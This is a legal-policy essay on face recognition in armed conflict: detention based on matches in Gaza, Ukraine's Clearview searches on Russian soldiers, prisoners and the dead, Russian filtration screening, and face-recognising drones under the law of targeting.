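| Israel's Incarceration of Unlawful Combatants Law (2002) | People who took part in hostile acts, directly or indirectly, or belong to a force that commits them, and who do not qualify as prisoners of war | Reasonable cause to believe this, and that release would harm state security | By a district court judge, then every six months |
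| Israeli military orders in the West Bank | Residents | A commander's reasonable belief that security requires it | By a military judge, for each order of up to six months |

Israel maintains that it has not occupied Gaza since it withdrew in 2005, while Amnesty and many others hold that the occupation continued because Israel kept effective control. This affects which article on detention applies and whether Israel may take detainees into its own territory, since Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier to deport civilians from occupied territory. The dispute makes little difference to what a face match can justify, because knowing only a man's name does not show that detaining him is "absolutely necessary" or that the security reasons for it are "imperative".

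The Israeli law looks easier to satisfy, because indirect participation or mere membership can be enough. In 2008 Israel's Supreme Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. It treated unlawful combatants as a category of civilians whom the Fourth Convention protects, and required clear and convincing evidence that the individual is dangerous. Under this reading, a tenuous connection to an armed group is not enough. The contacts the army cited as its reason for detaining Abu Toha would hardly pass that test.

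Customary law also forbids arbitrary detention in every kind of armed conflict. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids it too, and requires a legal basis for any detention, prompt reasons and access to a court. Israel joined the Covenant in 1991 but entered a derogation from Article 9, citing its state of emergency. It also denies that the Covenant binds it outside its territory, an argument the International Court of Justice rejected in 2004. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, holds that no emergency permits arbitrary detention. In its view, a state that interns someone must prove that the person poses a threat, and the burden of proof grows with the length of the detention.

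The tribunal under Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention would help few people wrongly flagged by face recognition, because it decides whether a captured fighter is entitled to prisoner-of-war status, and a man like Abu Toha denies that he fought at all. Some armies have given such tribunals a wider task. Under US Army rules from 1997, three officers decide on a preponderance of the evidence, and they can find that the captive is an innocent civilian who should go home. A panel with that power could correct a false match within days.

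Scanning everyone to find a few wanted people may itself be unlawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin argues that forced face scans on the road south could breach Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids coercing protected civilians to obtain information. The people scanned had no real choice, because Israel had ordered them to leave and reportedly used gunfire to move them through the checkpoints. She also relies on Article 27, which requires respect for the person. But Article 27 also lets a party to the conflict take necessary measures of control and security, which states have long understood to include registration and identity cards. Photographing faces at a checkpoint is similar to these measures, but keeping millions of the photographs for unrelated searches is harder to defend as necessary.

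### How long a match can justify holding someone

A match alone can probably justify a short stop to check whether the alert is right, which an identity card or a fingerprint may settle in minutes. But this depends on how accurate the alerts are. If fewer than one in a hundred is correct, as in the worst case of the hypothetical checkpoint, the soldiers are in effect stopping people at random, and an army that has seen those results should change the match threshold.

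Holding a man for a few hours of questioning needs more justification, since by then the soldiers know who he is. They should at least be able to read why he is on the list. If the entry ties him to a particular act, or if several sources name him independently, the interrogator has something to ask about. An entry with no specific intelligence behind it, which is how officers described Abu Toha's, gives an interrogator almost nothing to test. The detainee then tends to be asked to disprove the accusation, as when the soldier demanded that Abu Toha prove he was not in Hamas.

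In its 2001 appeal judgment on the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a party may hold civilians for a reasonable time while it works out who is a threat, but held that a lawful detention becomes unlawful if the party does not provide the review that Article 43 requires. On that approach, a detention based on an honest error might be lawful if soldiers correct the error within two days. The beating that Abu Toha describes would be illegal whether or not the match was right.

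A face match can't justify months of internment, because internment is meant to prevent a future danger and a man's face doesn't show what he will do. Nor can an army intern someone just because he might know something useful, although some of the people whom prisoners named were apparently sought for this reason. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that intelligence value alone is no ground for internment, and this follows from the text of the articles, which mention only security. If the need for intelligence counted as a security reason, an army could intern the neighbour of any fighter, and the word "imperative" would exclude almost nobody.

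Article 132 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also requires the detaining power to release an internee as soon as the reasons for interning him no longer exist. If the only reason was a false match, there was never a valid reason, and the detaining power must release him as soon as someone discovers the error.

### What a review body would need to see

A judge reviewing an internment that began with a match needs to check that the match is right, that the record is true, and that the man with this record is dangerous. Suppose 82% of alerts name the right person, as in the best case at the invented checkpoint. Suppose also that 80% of the entries are true, and that 80% of the people with a true entry are dangerous enough to intern. The last two figures are made up, and real ones may be much lower. The chance that a flagged man meets all three conditions is then 0.82 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 52%.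 A fingerprint that proved his identity would raise it only to 64%. Even coming close to the "clear and convincing" standard would take better evidence about the allegation against him.

To check the match, the judge would need both photographs, the score and threshold, the software version, and the other candidates the search returned. Fingerprints, documents and statements from relatives are stronger evidence of identity than all of these. Checking them should be quick in most cases. Abu Toha was carrying his Palestinian identity card, an American passport that was probably his son's, and an employee card from a UN agency.

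A judge assessing the allegation in a detainee's record would want to know who made it, when, how that person knew, and whether that person was in custody at the time. Ten reports that all repeat the same informant are worth little more than one. The UN Convention against Torture, which Israel has joined, bars the use in any proceedings of a name that interrogators extracted by torture. The file should also record any attempt to disprove the allegation, such as checking whether the man was in the country. Abu Toha told his captors that he had spent much of the previous four years in America, and border records could have confirmed it.

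To decide whether the detainee is dangerous, the judge needs evidence of his role and recent conduct, and a reason why a milder measure, such as an order to live in a particular place, would not be enough. The panel that periodically reviews the detention must consider these questions again. A face match looks as convincing after six months as it did on the first day, so a panel that only confirms the detainee's identity and renews the order has not reviewed the ground for internment.

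Prompt review also matters, because most errors of identity are easy to correct once someone checks. Israel's law originally required a judge to review the detention within 14 days of the order. In December 2023 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed temporary amendments that let the military hold people from Gaza for up to 45 days without an order and up to 75 days before a judge saw them. The amendments also greatly lengthened how long the authorities could deny a detainee a lawyer. Someone misidentified by face recognition could therefore spend ten weeks in detention before anyone independent checked the match.

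### Whether a detainee can learn of the match

Detainees have a right to know why they are being held. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires that they be told at the time of arrest. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I requires that they be told promptly, in a language they understand. Israel has not joined the Protocol, but many states regard Article 75 as customary law, which would bind Israel anyway.

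But the "reasons" a detainee must be given may not include the face recognition match. The Human Rights Committee says that a detainee must get enough facts to understand the substance of the complaint against him. The complaint against Abu Toha was that he belonged to Hamas, and a soldier did tell him that and roughly where the allegation came from. On a narrow reading, that was enough, because the camera was only the means by which soldiers found him. The better reading is that whether the army must disclose the match depends on what the detainee disputes. If he says the army has the wrong person, then how it identified him is the substance of the complaint, and he can't answer it without knowing about the match.

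Israeli law makes it unlikely that a detainee will learn of a face recognition match. Under the Unlawful Combatants Law, a court may depart from the ordinary rules of evidence and consider material that neither the detainee nor his lawyer sees, if disclosure would harm state security. Military judges in the West Bank have similar powers. Only the judge can then challenge the match, and the judge may not know there was one if the file just says that soldiers "identified" the man at a checkpoint. The army's refusal to discuss its capabilities in Gaza suggests that it would treat the use of face recognition as secret.

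The army has reason to hide where its cameras are and who its informants are, but much less reason to hide from a detainee that a camera photographed him, since tens of thousands of people walked through the same scanner. It could tell him that software matched his face to a stored photograph, show him both pictures and let him say whether the stored one is of him. That would reveal almost nothing about the system, and if he can point out that the other face is his cousin's, his case may need no further review.

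## Face recognition of soldiers, prisoners and the dead in Ukraine

Within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian officials were using face recognition to identify Russian soldiers. Ukraine had no files on most of the men it was fighting, so it searched photographs that the soldiers and their friends had posted online. Officials have also run searches on prisoners, people at checkpoints, war crimes suspects and missing children. Russia has fingerprinted and photographed Ukrainian civilians under its control.

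### A database copied from the web

The American company Clearview AI copies photographs of faces from public web pages. An official uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from. According to Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, the database held more than two billion images from Russian social media at the time of the invasion, and 40 billion images in total by November 2023. It has apparently grown since, as the headline of Vlačihová's Czech article on the company, *60 miliard tváří*, mentions 60 billion faces. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, told Bergengruen that states hold fingerprints and DNA for their own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies".

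A database this large contains many look-alikes. Even at a false match rate of one in a billion, a search of two billion Russian images would return two false matches on average, and a search of all 40 billion would return 40. Clearview claims an accuracy of 99.85%, but that figure may measure only how often a search finds a person who is in the database, not how often it returns false matches.

Scraped photographs have one advantage over mugshots, because they often link to a profile with a name, a home town and more pictures. An investigator can check the pictures for a tattoo or a unit badge, but a look-alike of the same age in the same army could pass some of these checks.

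### Who uses it, and for what

In April 2022 Ukraine had more than 200 accounts at five agencies and had run over 5,000 searches, according to a New York Times report summarised in IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022). By November 2023 Bergengruen counted more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies. Clearview charged them nothing. The figures for what they did with it come from people with an interest in the programme's success:

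| Use | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for all purposes | at least 350,000 by November 2023 | Clearview |
| Russian soldiers and officials identified | more than 230,000 | Bergengruen, from interviews with officials and the company |
| Dead soldiers named on a public website | more than 71,000 | Ukraine's interior ministry |
| Missing Ukrainian children traced to Russia or occupied territory | 198 | Prosecutors for Crimea |
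| Members of a pro-Russian militia in Crimea | more than 70 | Prosecutors for Crimea |
| Citizens who had lost their papers | more than 1,000 | Police, as quoted by Ton-That |

If the first two rows are correct, about two in three searches identified a Russian, even though officials also searched for children, drug dealers and Ukrainians without papers. That rate is very high for wartime pictures. Officials may have counted plausible matches as identifications, or included people they had identified by other means. None of the figures includes a count of identifications that were later confirmed.

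Ton-That said nobody should rely on Clearview alone to identify someone, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. He told The Record that users must enter a case number and a crime type, that an administrator at each agency can see every search, and that the company can cut off access. This leaves most of the supervision to the agencies. Privacy advocates told Bergengruen that Ukrainian officials have been reluctant to explain how long they keep the data.

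Prosecutors in war crimes cases tried to confirm face recognition matches by showing photographs to witnesses and victims. Slashdot's *How Ukraine Uses Facial Recognition Technology to Identify Dead Russian Soldiers* quotes a CNN report of one case in which face recognition identified a soldier and a Ukrainian then said that this man had tortured him after entering his home. A victim who saw his torturer in person is a better witness than the participants in Argueta's line-ups, but a search of billions of faces could still find a look-alike close enough to mislead him. The prosecution is safer if other evidence, such as phone records or unit rosters, places the soldier in the victim's village.

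Ukrainian officials also use Clearview to look for infiltrators at checkpoints, where a mistake could do harm before anyone corrects it. Albert Fox Cahn, head of an American anti-surveillance group, warned in the Reuters report that a mismatch could lead to civilian deaths. Ukraine has not published how many people its soldiers stopped after a match, or how many of those matches were wrong.

Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, still named Clearview among the companies active in Ukraine, but no newer count of users or searches seems to be public. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that in October 2026 Clearview was contesting a British fine and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business.

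### Why dead faces are hard to match

Developers train face recognition almost entirely on living people. After death the muscles go slack, the eyes cloud over and the skin changes colour, and later the face swells and decomposes. Burns and wounds can destroy the features around the eyes and mouth that software uses to line up an image. These changes make the template less like the one from a smiling portrait on a Russian social network, so the right man's score falls and strangers may rank above him. Inverse quotes a Reuters warning that clouded eyes, injuries and blank expressions could make matches on the dead unreliable. Even with living people, error rates can exceed 20% on poor photographs, according to *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025).

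Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, reported better results. He told Bergengruen that Clearview could often identify dead soldiers from grainy photos, even when their eyes were closed or their faces partly burned. This is believable, since recent algorithms cope well with other kinds of damage to an image. But Tymchenko gave no miss rate, and an official who gets a plausible profile for a burned face can't easily tell whether it belongs to the dead man or a look-alike.

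Fingerprints and irises would be better evidence than a face match. Research cited by Zwanenburg found that examiners can collect them for up to four days after death in warm seasons and for fifty or more in winter. Ukraine can rarely use them, because it would need the Russian army's records for comparison. DNA lasts much longer but requires a sample from a relative or from the dead person's belongings. In practice, a face match gives investigators a name to check against the identity disc, documents, tattoos or DNA.

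Article 16 of the First Geneva Convention requires each side to record anything that may help to identify an enemy soldier whose body it holds. Article 17 requires a careful examination before burial, medical if possible, to establish who he was. Neither article mentions biometrics, but Zwanenburg concludes that both allow biometrics to be used. The law also bans mutilating the dead. In 2013 an Australian corporal in Afghanistan cut the hands off dead fighters and said he had been short of time to collect their biometrics. Zwanenburg considers this arguably a breach of the ban.

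### Whether Ukraine has named the wrong man

None of the published accounts describes a confirmed case in which Clearview led Ukraine to misidentify a body or a prisoner. The closest is a dispute reported by The Washington Post and quoted in *Ukraine using ClearviewAI facial recognition to identify Russian war dead*. A stranger sent a Russian mother a photograph of a body and said it was her son. She replied that it wasn't him, and the stranger then sent a picture of a gloved hand holding the man's military documents.

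If the documents came from that body, they are much stronger evidence than the face, and the mother was probably refusing to believe the news. But a mother knows her son's face far better than any software or official does. Injuries could mislead both her and the software. No one reported a DNA test.

The lack of confirmed errors is weak evidence that few occurred, because families that received the wrong photograph had little reason to report it. Some families feared trouble with the Russian authorities if they had contact with Ukrainians, and the military told others to do nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers' Families Get Answers From the Enemy* (2022). The relatives of one captured soldier, Artysh Namchal, apparently never replied to the Ukrainian journalist who was looking for them.

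### Photographs sent to families

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, confirmed that officials were using Clearview to find dead soldiers' social media accounts and then writing to their relatives. He described this to Reuters as a courtesy to mothers, so they could collect the bodies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine uses AI to identify slain Russian soldiers* (2022).

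By April the IT Army, a force of volunteer hackers directed by the government, said it had identified 582 bodies and informed relatives, sending them photographs of the corpses. The Week's *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers* took this claim from the group's video. Ton-That said Clearview had given the IT Army no accounts, and that the police and other users had a policy of telling families humanely. He said someone might have shared a screenshot, according to a copy of the interview in the AI Incident Database. The company's account and the volunteers' video are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear which software the volunteers used.

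Fedorov later gave a different reason for sending the pictures. According to Slashdot, he told CNN in May that his ministry had identified about 300 cases, and that one goal was to fight Russian propaganda and show Russians that there was a real war. Newser's *Ukraine IDs Russian Bodies, Contacts Soldiers' Mothers* reports that one woman who had received a picture of her son's body asked the sender, "Do you want me to die?", apparently in the same exchange as the disputed identification.

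Families have a strong claim to be told when a relative has died. Article 32 of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, refers to their right to know what happened to their relatives, and customary law requires the parties to pass on any information they have. Russia stopped updating its death toll on 25 March 2022, leaving many families without an official source.

Under the Conventions, each side sends what it has recorded about the enemy's dead to its national information bureau. The bureau passes this to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, which forwards it to the dead soldier's own country. In a legal analysis, IFHV, a German research institute, finds nothing in the treaties, the commentaries or state practice that calls for a party to write to relatives or send them pictures of corpses. It argues that the rules are meant to give families accurate information without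 unnecessary pain.

The official route also makes errors easier to catch. The soldier's own army can check a serial number against its records and has access to fingerprints or relatives' DNA. A volunteer who messages a mother directly skips these checks, and she can hardly verify the claim herself. But the official route works only if Russia tells the family, so there is a reasonable case for contacting relatives who would otherwise hear nothing. That justifies a careful message, preferably after someone has checked the documents, with a photograph only if the family asks for one, but not sending a picture of a corpse to influence Russian opinion.

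It is less clear whether the photographs broke a specific rule. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that states must keep the remains of the dead from public curiosity, but a private message to one woman is not obviously public. Grote (2025) argues in *Data and the dead* that publishing identifiable pictures of dead people online would usually expose them to public curiosity. She accepts that sharing an image of a dead person is not ill-treatment if there is no intent or risk of causing suffering or humiliation. The messages to mothers plainly risked causing suffering, but to the living rather than the dead.

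A Clearview search on a dead man's face can also lead to his friends, partner and parents, most of whom are in Russia. Grote gives the example of a state that forwards an intimate letter found on a dead soldier to his home country, where officials use it to persecute his boyfriend. The Fourth Geneva Convention's rules on civilians require the tracing agency to withhold information that could harm the person concerned or his relatives. Direct messages on a Russian social network do not go through this check.

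### Prisoners and public curiosity

Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity". The ICRC reads this broadly. Mahnad (2022), in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity*, explains that the protection covers images and personal data that identify a prisoner, even if he appears to agree and nobody mocks him. A prisoner depends entirely on his captors, so his consent means little. Exposure can also endanger him after release, when people at home may treat his surrender as betrayal.

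The ICRC accepts exceptions, for example when a prisoner is missing and publicity may save him, or when he is wanted for prosecution. Even then, anything released must still respect his dignity.

VanLandingham (2023) argues that the ICRC presents the law it would like as existing law. She holds that Article 13 allows the publication of images that do not humiliate prisoners, and that overstating the rule weakens the law of war as a whole. She and the ICRC disagree about whether identifying a prisoner is itself the harm. The ICRC's reading better accounts for the danger prisoners face after release, since a respectful photograph identifies a man to his enemies at home as well as a humiliating one does. VanLandingham's reading is closer to the surrounding text, because Article 13 lists "public curiosity" alongside violence, intimidation and insults.

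Ukraine's "Look for Your Own" project was a public database of Russians whom Ukraine had killed or captured. Its manager, Andrusiv, writes in *The "Look for Your Own" Project* that its purpose was exclusively humanitarian. Letting relatives search for a name is gentler than sending them an unrequested picture of a corpse. But anyone could search the database, including a prisoner's commanders and neighbours, so on the ICRC's reading the prisoners' names should have gone to the tracing agency instead. If a name came from a false match, publishing it would wrongly identify a man who was never captured as having surrendered.

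Whether Article 13 also protects the dead is disputed. The ICRC's commentary extends it to prisoners who have died. William Casey Biggerstaff, a critic whom Grote cites, doubts that a soldier who died on the battlefield was ever in the enemy's hands. If he was not, the article would not cover him. Grote notes that, according to the ICRC's separate commentary on the First Convention, nobody may publish photographs taken to identify the dead.

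### Taking biometrics from a prisoner who refuses

Under Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention, a prisoner of war must give only his surname, first names, rank, date of birth and serial number. If he refuses, his captors may restrict the privileges of his rank, but may not threaten him or treat him worse. Lawyers disagree about whether they may then take his fingerprints or photograph his face to identify him.

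Zwanenburg sets out two readings. On the strict one, compelling a prisoner to give up his biometrics is a penalty the article does not allow. The article also requires captors to establish identity "by all possible means" only when a prisoner is physically or mentally unable to state it, which suggests they may not do so when he refuses. The ICRC's commentary mentions biometrics only in connection with prisoners who are unable to answer.

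On the permissive reading, a fingerprint scan identifies a captive without punishing him, which helps to prevent his disappearance. The commentary on the First Convention says that captors may fingerprint or photograph a wounded or sick soldier. It doesn't mention consent for either, but it generally requires consent for a DNA sample. Norway's military manual allows captors to take fingerprints, DNA, voice samples and iris scans from prisoners of war, and American doctrine calls for collecting biometrics from every detainee.

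The permissive reading seems stronger for a photograph, because a camera needs no cooperation from the prisoner. Article 17 also lets a soldier's own army put his fingerprints on his identity card, so the drafters did not think of a fingerprint as a secret he was entitled to keep. The permissive reading is weaker if guards force a prisoner's fingers onto a scanner, because the article forbids coercion to obtain information "of any kind".

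Neither reading covers the personal information that Clearview can reveal. Unlike a fingerprint search, which returns a record, its search of the web can return a prisoner's home town, his friends and his mother's profile, all of which Article 17 lets him withhold. Looking at public pages is probably lawful intelligence work. But if an interrogator mentions the mother to frighten him, that is a threat, which the article forbids however the interrogator learned her name.

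### Filtration in Russian-held territory

"Filtration" is the security screening that Russian forces and their local allies have imposed on civilians in occupied parts of Ukraine, including people fleeing Mariupol in 2022. People who went through it that year told Human Rights Watch that officials took their fingerprints, photographed their faces from the front and side, searched their bodies and phones, and asked about their political views. Officials detained some people they suspected of links to the Ukrainian military or nationalist groups.

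As with Abu Toha, a correct match would not confirm the suspicion, which came from what officials found on a phone or inferred from an answer. The risk also continues after the screening, because posed front and side photographs are much better reference images than pictures scraped from the web and would work well in any later face recognition search.

There is much less public evidence of face recognition in the occupied areas. Russia has the technology, and Moscow police have used it in the metro to find protesters and men avoiding the draft. The Russian service FindClone has for years let users search VKontakte by face, although Ton-That told Ukrinform that Russia had nothing like Clearview (*Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That*). It isn't publicly known whether officials search the filtration photographs by face, or how long they keep them.

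The Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on coercing civilians for information, which Andersin invoked against the face scans in Gaza, also applies here. Zwanenburg notes that the ICRC's older commentary allows force where the Convention authorises a measure, such as internment, so a captor could arguably compel an internee to give fingerprints. But most people in filtration were not internees and were only trying to leave. Russia could also rely on the security measures that Article 27 allows, and a simple identity check might qualify. But taking biometrics from everyone who passes is hard to call necessary when officials use the same screening to question people about their politics. Zwanenburg also doubts that consent to enrolment is genuine when people must enrol to receive aid, and the same doubt applies when they must enrol to pass a checkpoint.

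## Face recognition in targeting and the duty to verify

Ukraine has mostly used face recognition on people who were already dead, captured or standing at a checkpoint. An army could also use it to choose whom to attack. Soldiers who detain the wrong person can release him when they find the mistake, but they cannot undo an attack, so the law of war depends heavily on checks made beforehand. No publicly documented attack has relied on a face match. Armies have bought some of the equipment that would make such an attack possible, and companies advertise much more.

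### Drones that recognise faces

In the best-documented purchase, the US Air Force Research Laboratory hired the Seattle company RealNetworks in October 2021, for $729,056, to put its face recognition software, SAFR, on a small autonomous drone. HigherGov's *FA864922P0006*, a public record of the contract, lists the purpose as identification and intelligence-gathering. The drone was supposed to give a remote operator useful information even with poor communications. The project summary also lists "real-time autonomous response by the robot" as a possible result, but does not describe what the robot would do.

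RealNetworks finished the work by the end of 2022, according to TechSpot's *USAF begins implementing facial recognition on some of its drone fleet*. The company claimed an accuracy of 98.85% and suggested rescue missions, perimeter protection and domestic searches as uses. SAFR now advertises a version for military drones that takes up less than 25 megabytes and runs entirely offline. Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe the 2021 purchase as software for target acquisition, but that description goes further than the contract record. The Air Force paid for research on a reconnaissance drone, and there is no public evidence that it armed one.

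American agencies have also paid for research on recognising people from further away. Popular Science's *Army Developing Drones That Can Recognize Your Face From a Distance* describes an earlier Army contract with the company Progeny, which built a model of a person's face and then searched for that face in low-resolution video. Beyond about 230 metres, Progeny relied on height, build, skin colour, age and sex. These traits may help a drone follow one man through a crowd, but too many people share them for the drone to establish who he is. According to Zwanenburg, a later US intelligence research programme aims at "whole body" identification from drones.

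The Kargu is the armed drone that reports most often link to face recognition. Made by the Turkish company STM, it is a loitering munition, a drone that carries an explosive and dives into its target. STM's chief executive told the newspaper Hürriyet that it has face recognition, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkish army to receive 500 swarming drones with facial recognition feature*. In 2019, Biometric Update's *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio* had already reported Turkey's plan to put such drones into service.

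STM's own claims are more modest. Its company article *AA TOURS STATE OF THE ART TURKISH UAV MAKER* (2020) reported more than 500 orders and praised the drone's "machine vision", but did not mention faces. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, advertises software that detects, classifies and tracks objects, but does not list face recognition. It states that the operator carries out the strike.

Valpolini (2025), in *IDEF 2025*, counts more than ten export customers for the Kargu drone on three continents, and Yaylali, in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, reports a first contract with a European member of NATO. These sales don't establish that any buyer has a Kargu that can look for a particular person. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Kargu drones were among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not mention face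 recognition.

### Claims about strikes

The most specific claims about the use of face recognition in targeting concern Israeli strikes on Hezbollah. They come from two articles on Kataeb, the website of a Lebanese party opposed to Hezbollah. *Hezbollah Officials Undergo Facial Surgery to Evade Israeli Surveillance* quotes a telecommunications expert, Bashir al-Taghrini, who said that Israel checks a target's facial features and voice before an assassination, and that its combined data approach 99% accuracy. *From Satellites to Biometrics* quotes another expert, who said that drones confirm targets by body movement and biometrics, not by face alone. Both men are outside commentators, and the articles cite no documents for these claims. The 99% figure means very little without an explanation of how it could have been measured.

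The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, used commercial face recognition tools to identify gunmen from the attack of 7 October 2023, in one case starting from a news photographer's picture of men in a pickup truck. These identifications do not show that anyone later used face recognition to find or strike the gunmen.

Face recognition may well have contributed to killings less directly. Israeli intelligence used it to compile its list of people who took part in the October attack, and the US Army's Afghanistan handbook made biometrics part of the targeting process. In such cases the match supplies a name weeks or months before the person is attacked, and soldiers then find him through phones, informants or surveillance. A false match at that stage is hard to notice, because everyone who works on the file afterwards is looking for the wrong man and may well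 find him without discovering the error.

The Congressional Research Service reported in 2024 that the United States was not known to be developing weapons that select and attack targets without human control. No US rule forbids such weapons or the use of biometrics in them. Manufacturers in China and Russia have said they are developing such weapons, which could include biometrics.

### Distinction

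Under the principle of distinction, a person is usually a lawful target because of their uniform or conduct, not their name. Rosenzweig and Pacholska therefore see face recognition as useful mainly when the attacker already has information that a particular person belongs to an armed group and is a threat.

An army that works from a list of names can end up attacking people for what they did in the past. A man who fought in 2023 and then left his armed group may have regained his protection as a civilian, but face recognition will still match him to the list.

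Rosenzweig and Pacholska argue that if a false match leads to an attack on a civilian, the question is whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target, since the law does not demand certainty. They add that relying on software that is too unreliable could itself breach a duty of care, and that a death caused this way could violate the right to life.

In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine. It found that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, and it held Russia responsible because nobody had taken proper steps to check.

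### How much doubt rules out an attack

Zwanenburg reads the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I as applying whenever a reasonable attacker would hesitate. He adds in the Lieber Institute's *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) that the rule does not appear to be customary law, in which case it binds only states that joined the Protocol. Some of those states have qualified it. When it ratified the Protocol, Britain declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

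The United States long denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians in cases of doubt. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are lawful targets. This is close to the rule in Additional Protocol I, though it does not specify how strong the information must be. Israel has not joined the Protocol either, but its Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information about both the identity and the activity of a civilian before attacking them as a participant in hostilities. A face match bears only on identity, so it cannot meet this requirement alone.

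The Protocol does not express doubt as a number, but some arithmetic shows how much a match can leave. Suppose a drone is looking for one man. It compares the faces of 500 people with his photograph, and if he is among them it will recognise him nine times out of ten. The chance that an alert is correct then depends on the false match rate and on how likely he was to be there in the first place:

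| False match rate | Chance that the man is among the 500 | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 8% |

A reasonable attacker would surely hesitate if a match had an 8% chance of being correct, and I would expect the same at 47%. At 90%, one attack in ten would still hit the wrong person, so skipping another check would be hard to justify if there was time for one.

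The rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for poor images, because even a threshold that loose missed many genuine pairs in Geradts's simulated video.

Most of the certainty in the top row comes from what the army knew before the drone took off. A match adds a lot if an informant has placed the man in a particular house, but a match with the same score is weak evidence if the drone is flying over a market in case he turns up. All these figures assume that the man's file is accurate.

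### Feasible checks

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances. According to Zwanenburg, a commander must also make a reasonable effort to find relevant information, not just weigh the information already available. For biometrics, he suggests asking whether the force has a system that works at a distance, whether other units need it more urgently, whether it is fast enough for a target who may soon leave, and how accurate it is in that day's dust, fog or heat.

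Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that the Pentagon's revised manual words the duty differently, referring to taking feasible precautions and leaving out the word "everything". This would change nothing in most attacks, but it could matter when several checks are available. The Protocol's wording suggests making every practicable check, while the American wording gives the commander more room to choose.

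William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applies the duty to the biometric system as well as to the target. Zwanenburg reports his view that attackers would probably have to take reasonable steps to check that the source of the identification is reliable, that the equipment works, and that malfunction, interference or deception has not corrupted the result. Zwanenburg also describes glasses and hats with printed patterns that cause face recognition to give wrong answers, and manipulated training data that leaves a hidden weakness for an adversary to exploit later. Besides hiding its members, an armed group could use these methods to make the software mistake somebody else for its commander, and the drone would then attack that person.

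### Cancelling an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A face match can become less convincing as a drone gets closer, and a man who scored highly from the side may score poorly once he turns towards the camera. Video also raises the risk of a false match, because a drone records many frames of each person, and software that reports a match on the best frame gives every stranger many chances to resemble the target. An army that takes the duty to cancel seriously would keep comparing until the last moment and treat a low score on a clear frame as a reason to stop.

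Someone or something must also be able to stop the attack. STM advertises that the Kargu can abort its mission and return. An offline drone is attractive where the enemy jams radio signals, but if it attacks on its own, nobody can call it off when the target's name is removed from the list or soldiers find the real target elsewhere. Face recognition also cannot detect whether the person is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and in either case an attack would be unlawful even if the match was correct.

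### Constant care

Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, so it covers much more than attacks. It arguably applies when analysts add a name to a watchlist, when an engineer sets the threshold and when a unit decides which villages to film. This breadth matters for face recognition because a careless choice can make a wrong attack likely months later, even if the crew that carries it out does its job properly.

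Lawyers have traditionally understood the duty as one to avoid physical harm. According to Zwanenburg, the legal scholar Asaf Lubin argues that it also protects civilians' personal data. Zwanenburg treats this as a proposal, not settled law. On either view, the duty covers a targeting list that leads to an attack.

### A unit that acts on a drone's match, and a drone that acts alone

Rosenzweig and Pacholska consider two scenarios. In scenario A, an elite unit is sent to kill a particular person. A drone scans the area and matches his face, and the unit's commander gives the order to attack. In scenario B, an armed drone is sent to kill a particular woman when she is alone in a secluded place. It scans the area, matches her face and kills her without any further human decision.

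In both, they assume that the person is a lawful target, that the need to act is urgent, that the attack will not cause excessive harm to others, and that nothing short of killing would remove the threat. These assumptions isolate the question of identity, but they also exclude most of the ways a targeted killing can go wrong. The assumption that the person is a lawful target, for example, depends on the information in their file being correct.

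Rosenzweig and Pacholska see no legal difference between the scenarios if the commander in scenario A attacks as soon as the drone reports a match. That seems right, since a commander who adds no information has not verified anything. The scenarios differ only if the unit can check the match and does so. Rosenzweig and Pacholska place this check either where the software makes the comparison, before the result goes out, or with the soldiers who carry out the attack. Either check takes time, and soldiers who move closer for a better look may get shot. Rosenzweig and Pacholska write that the commander may have to call off the attack if the threat is not immediate and another opportunity is likely.

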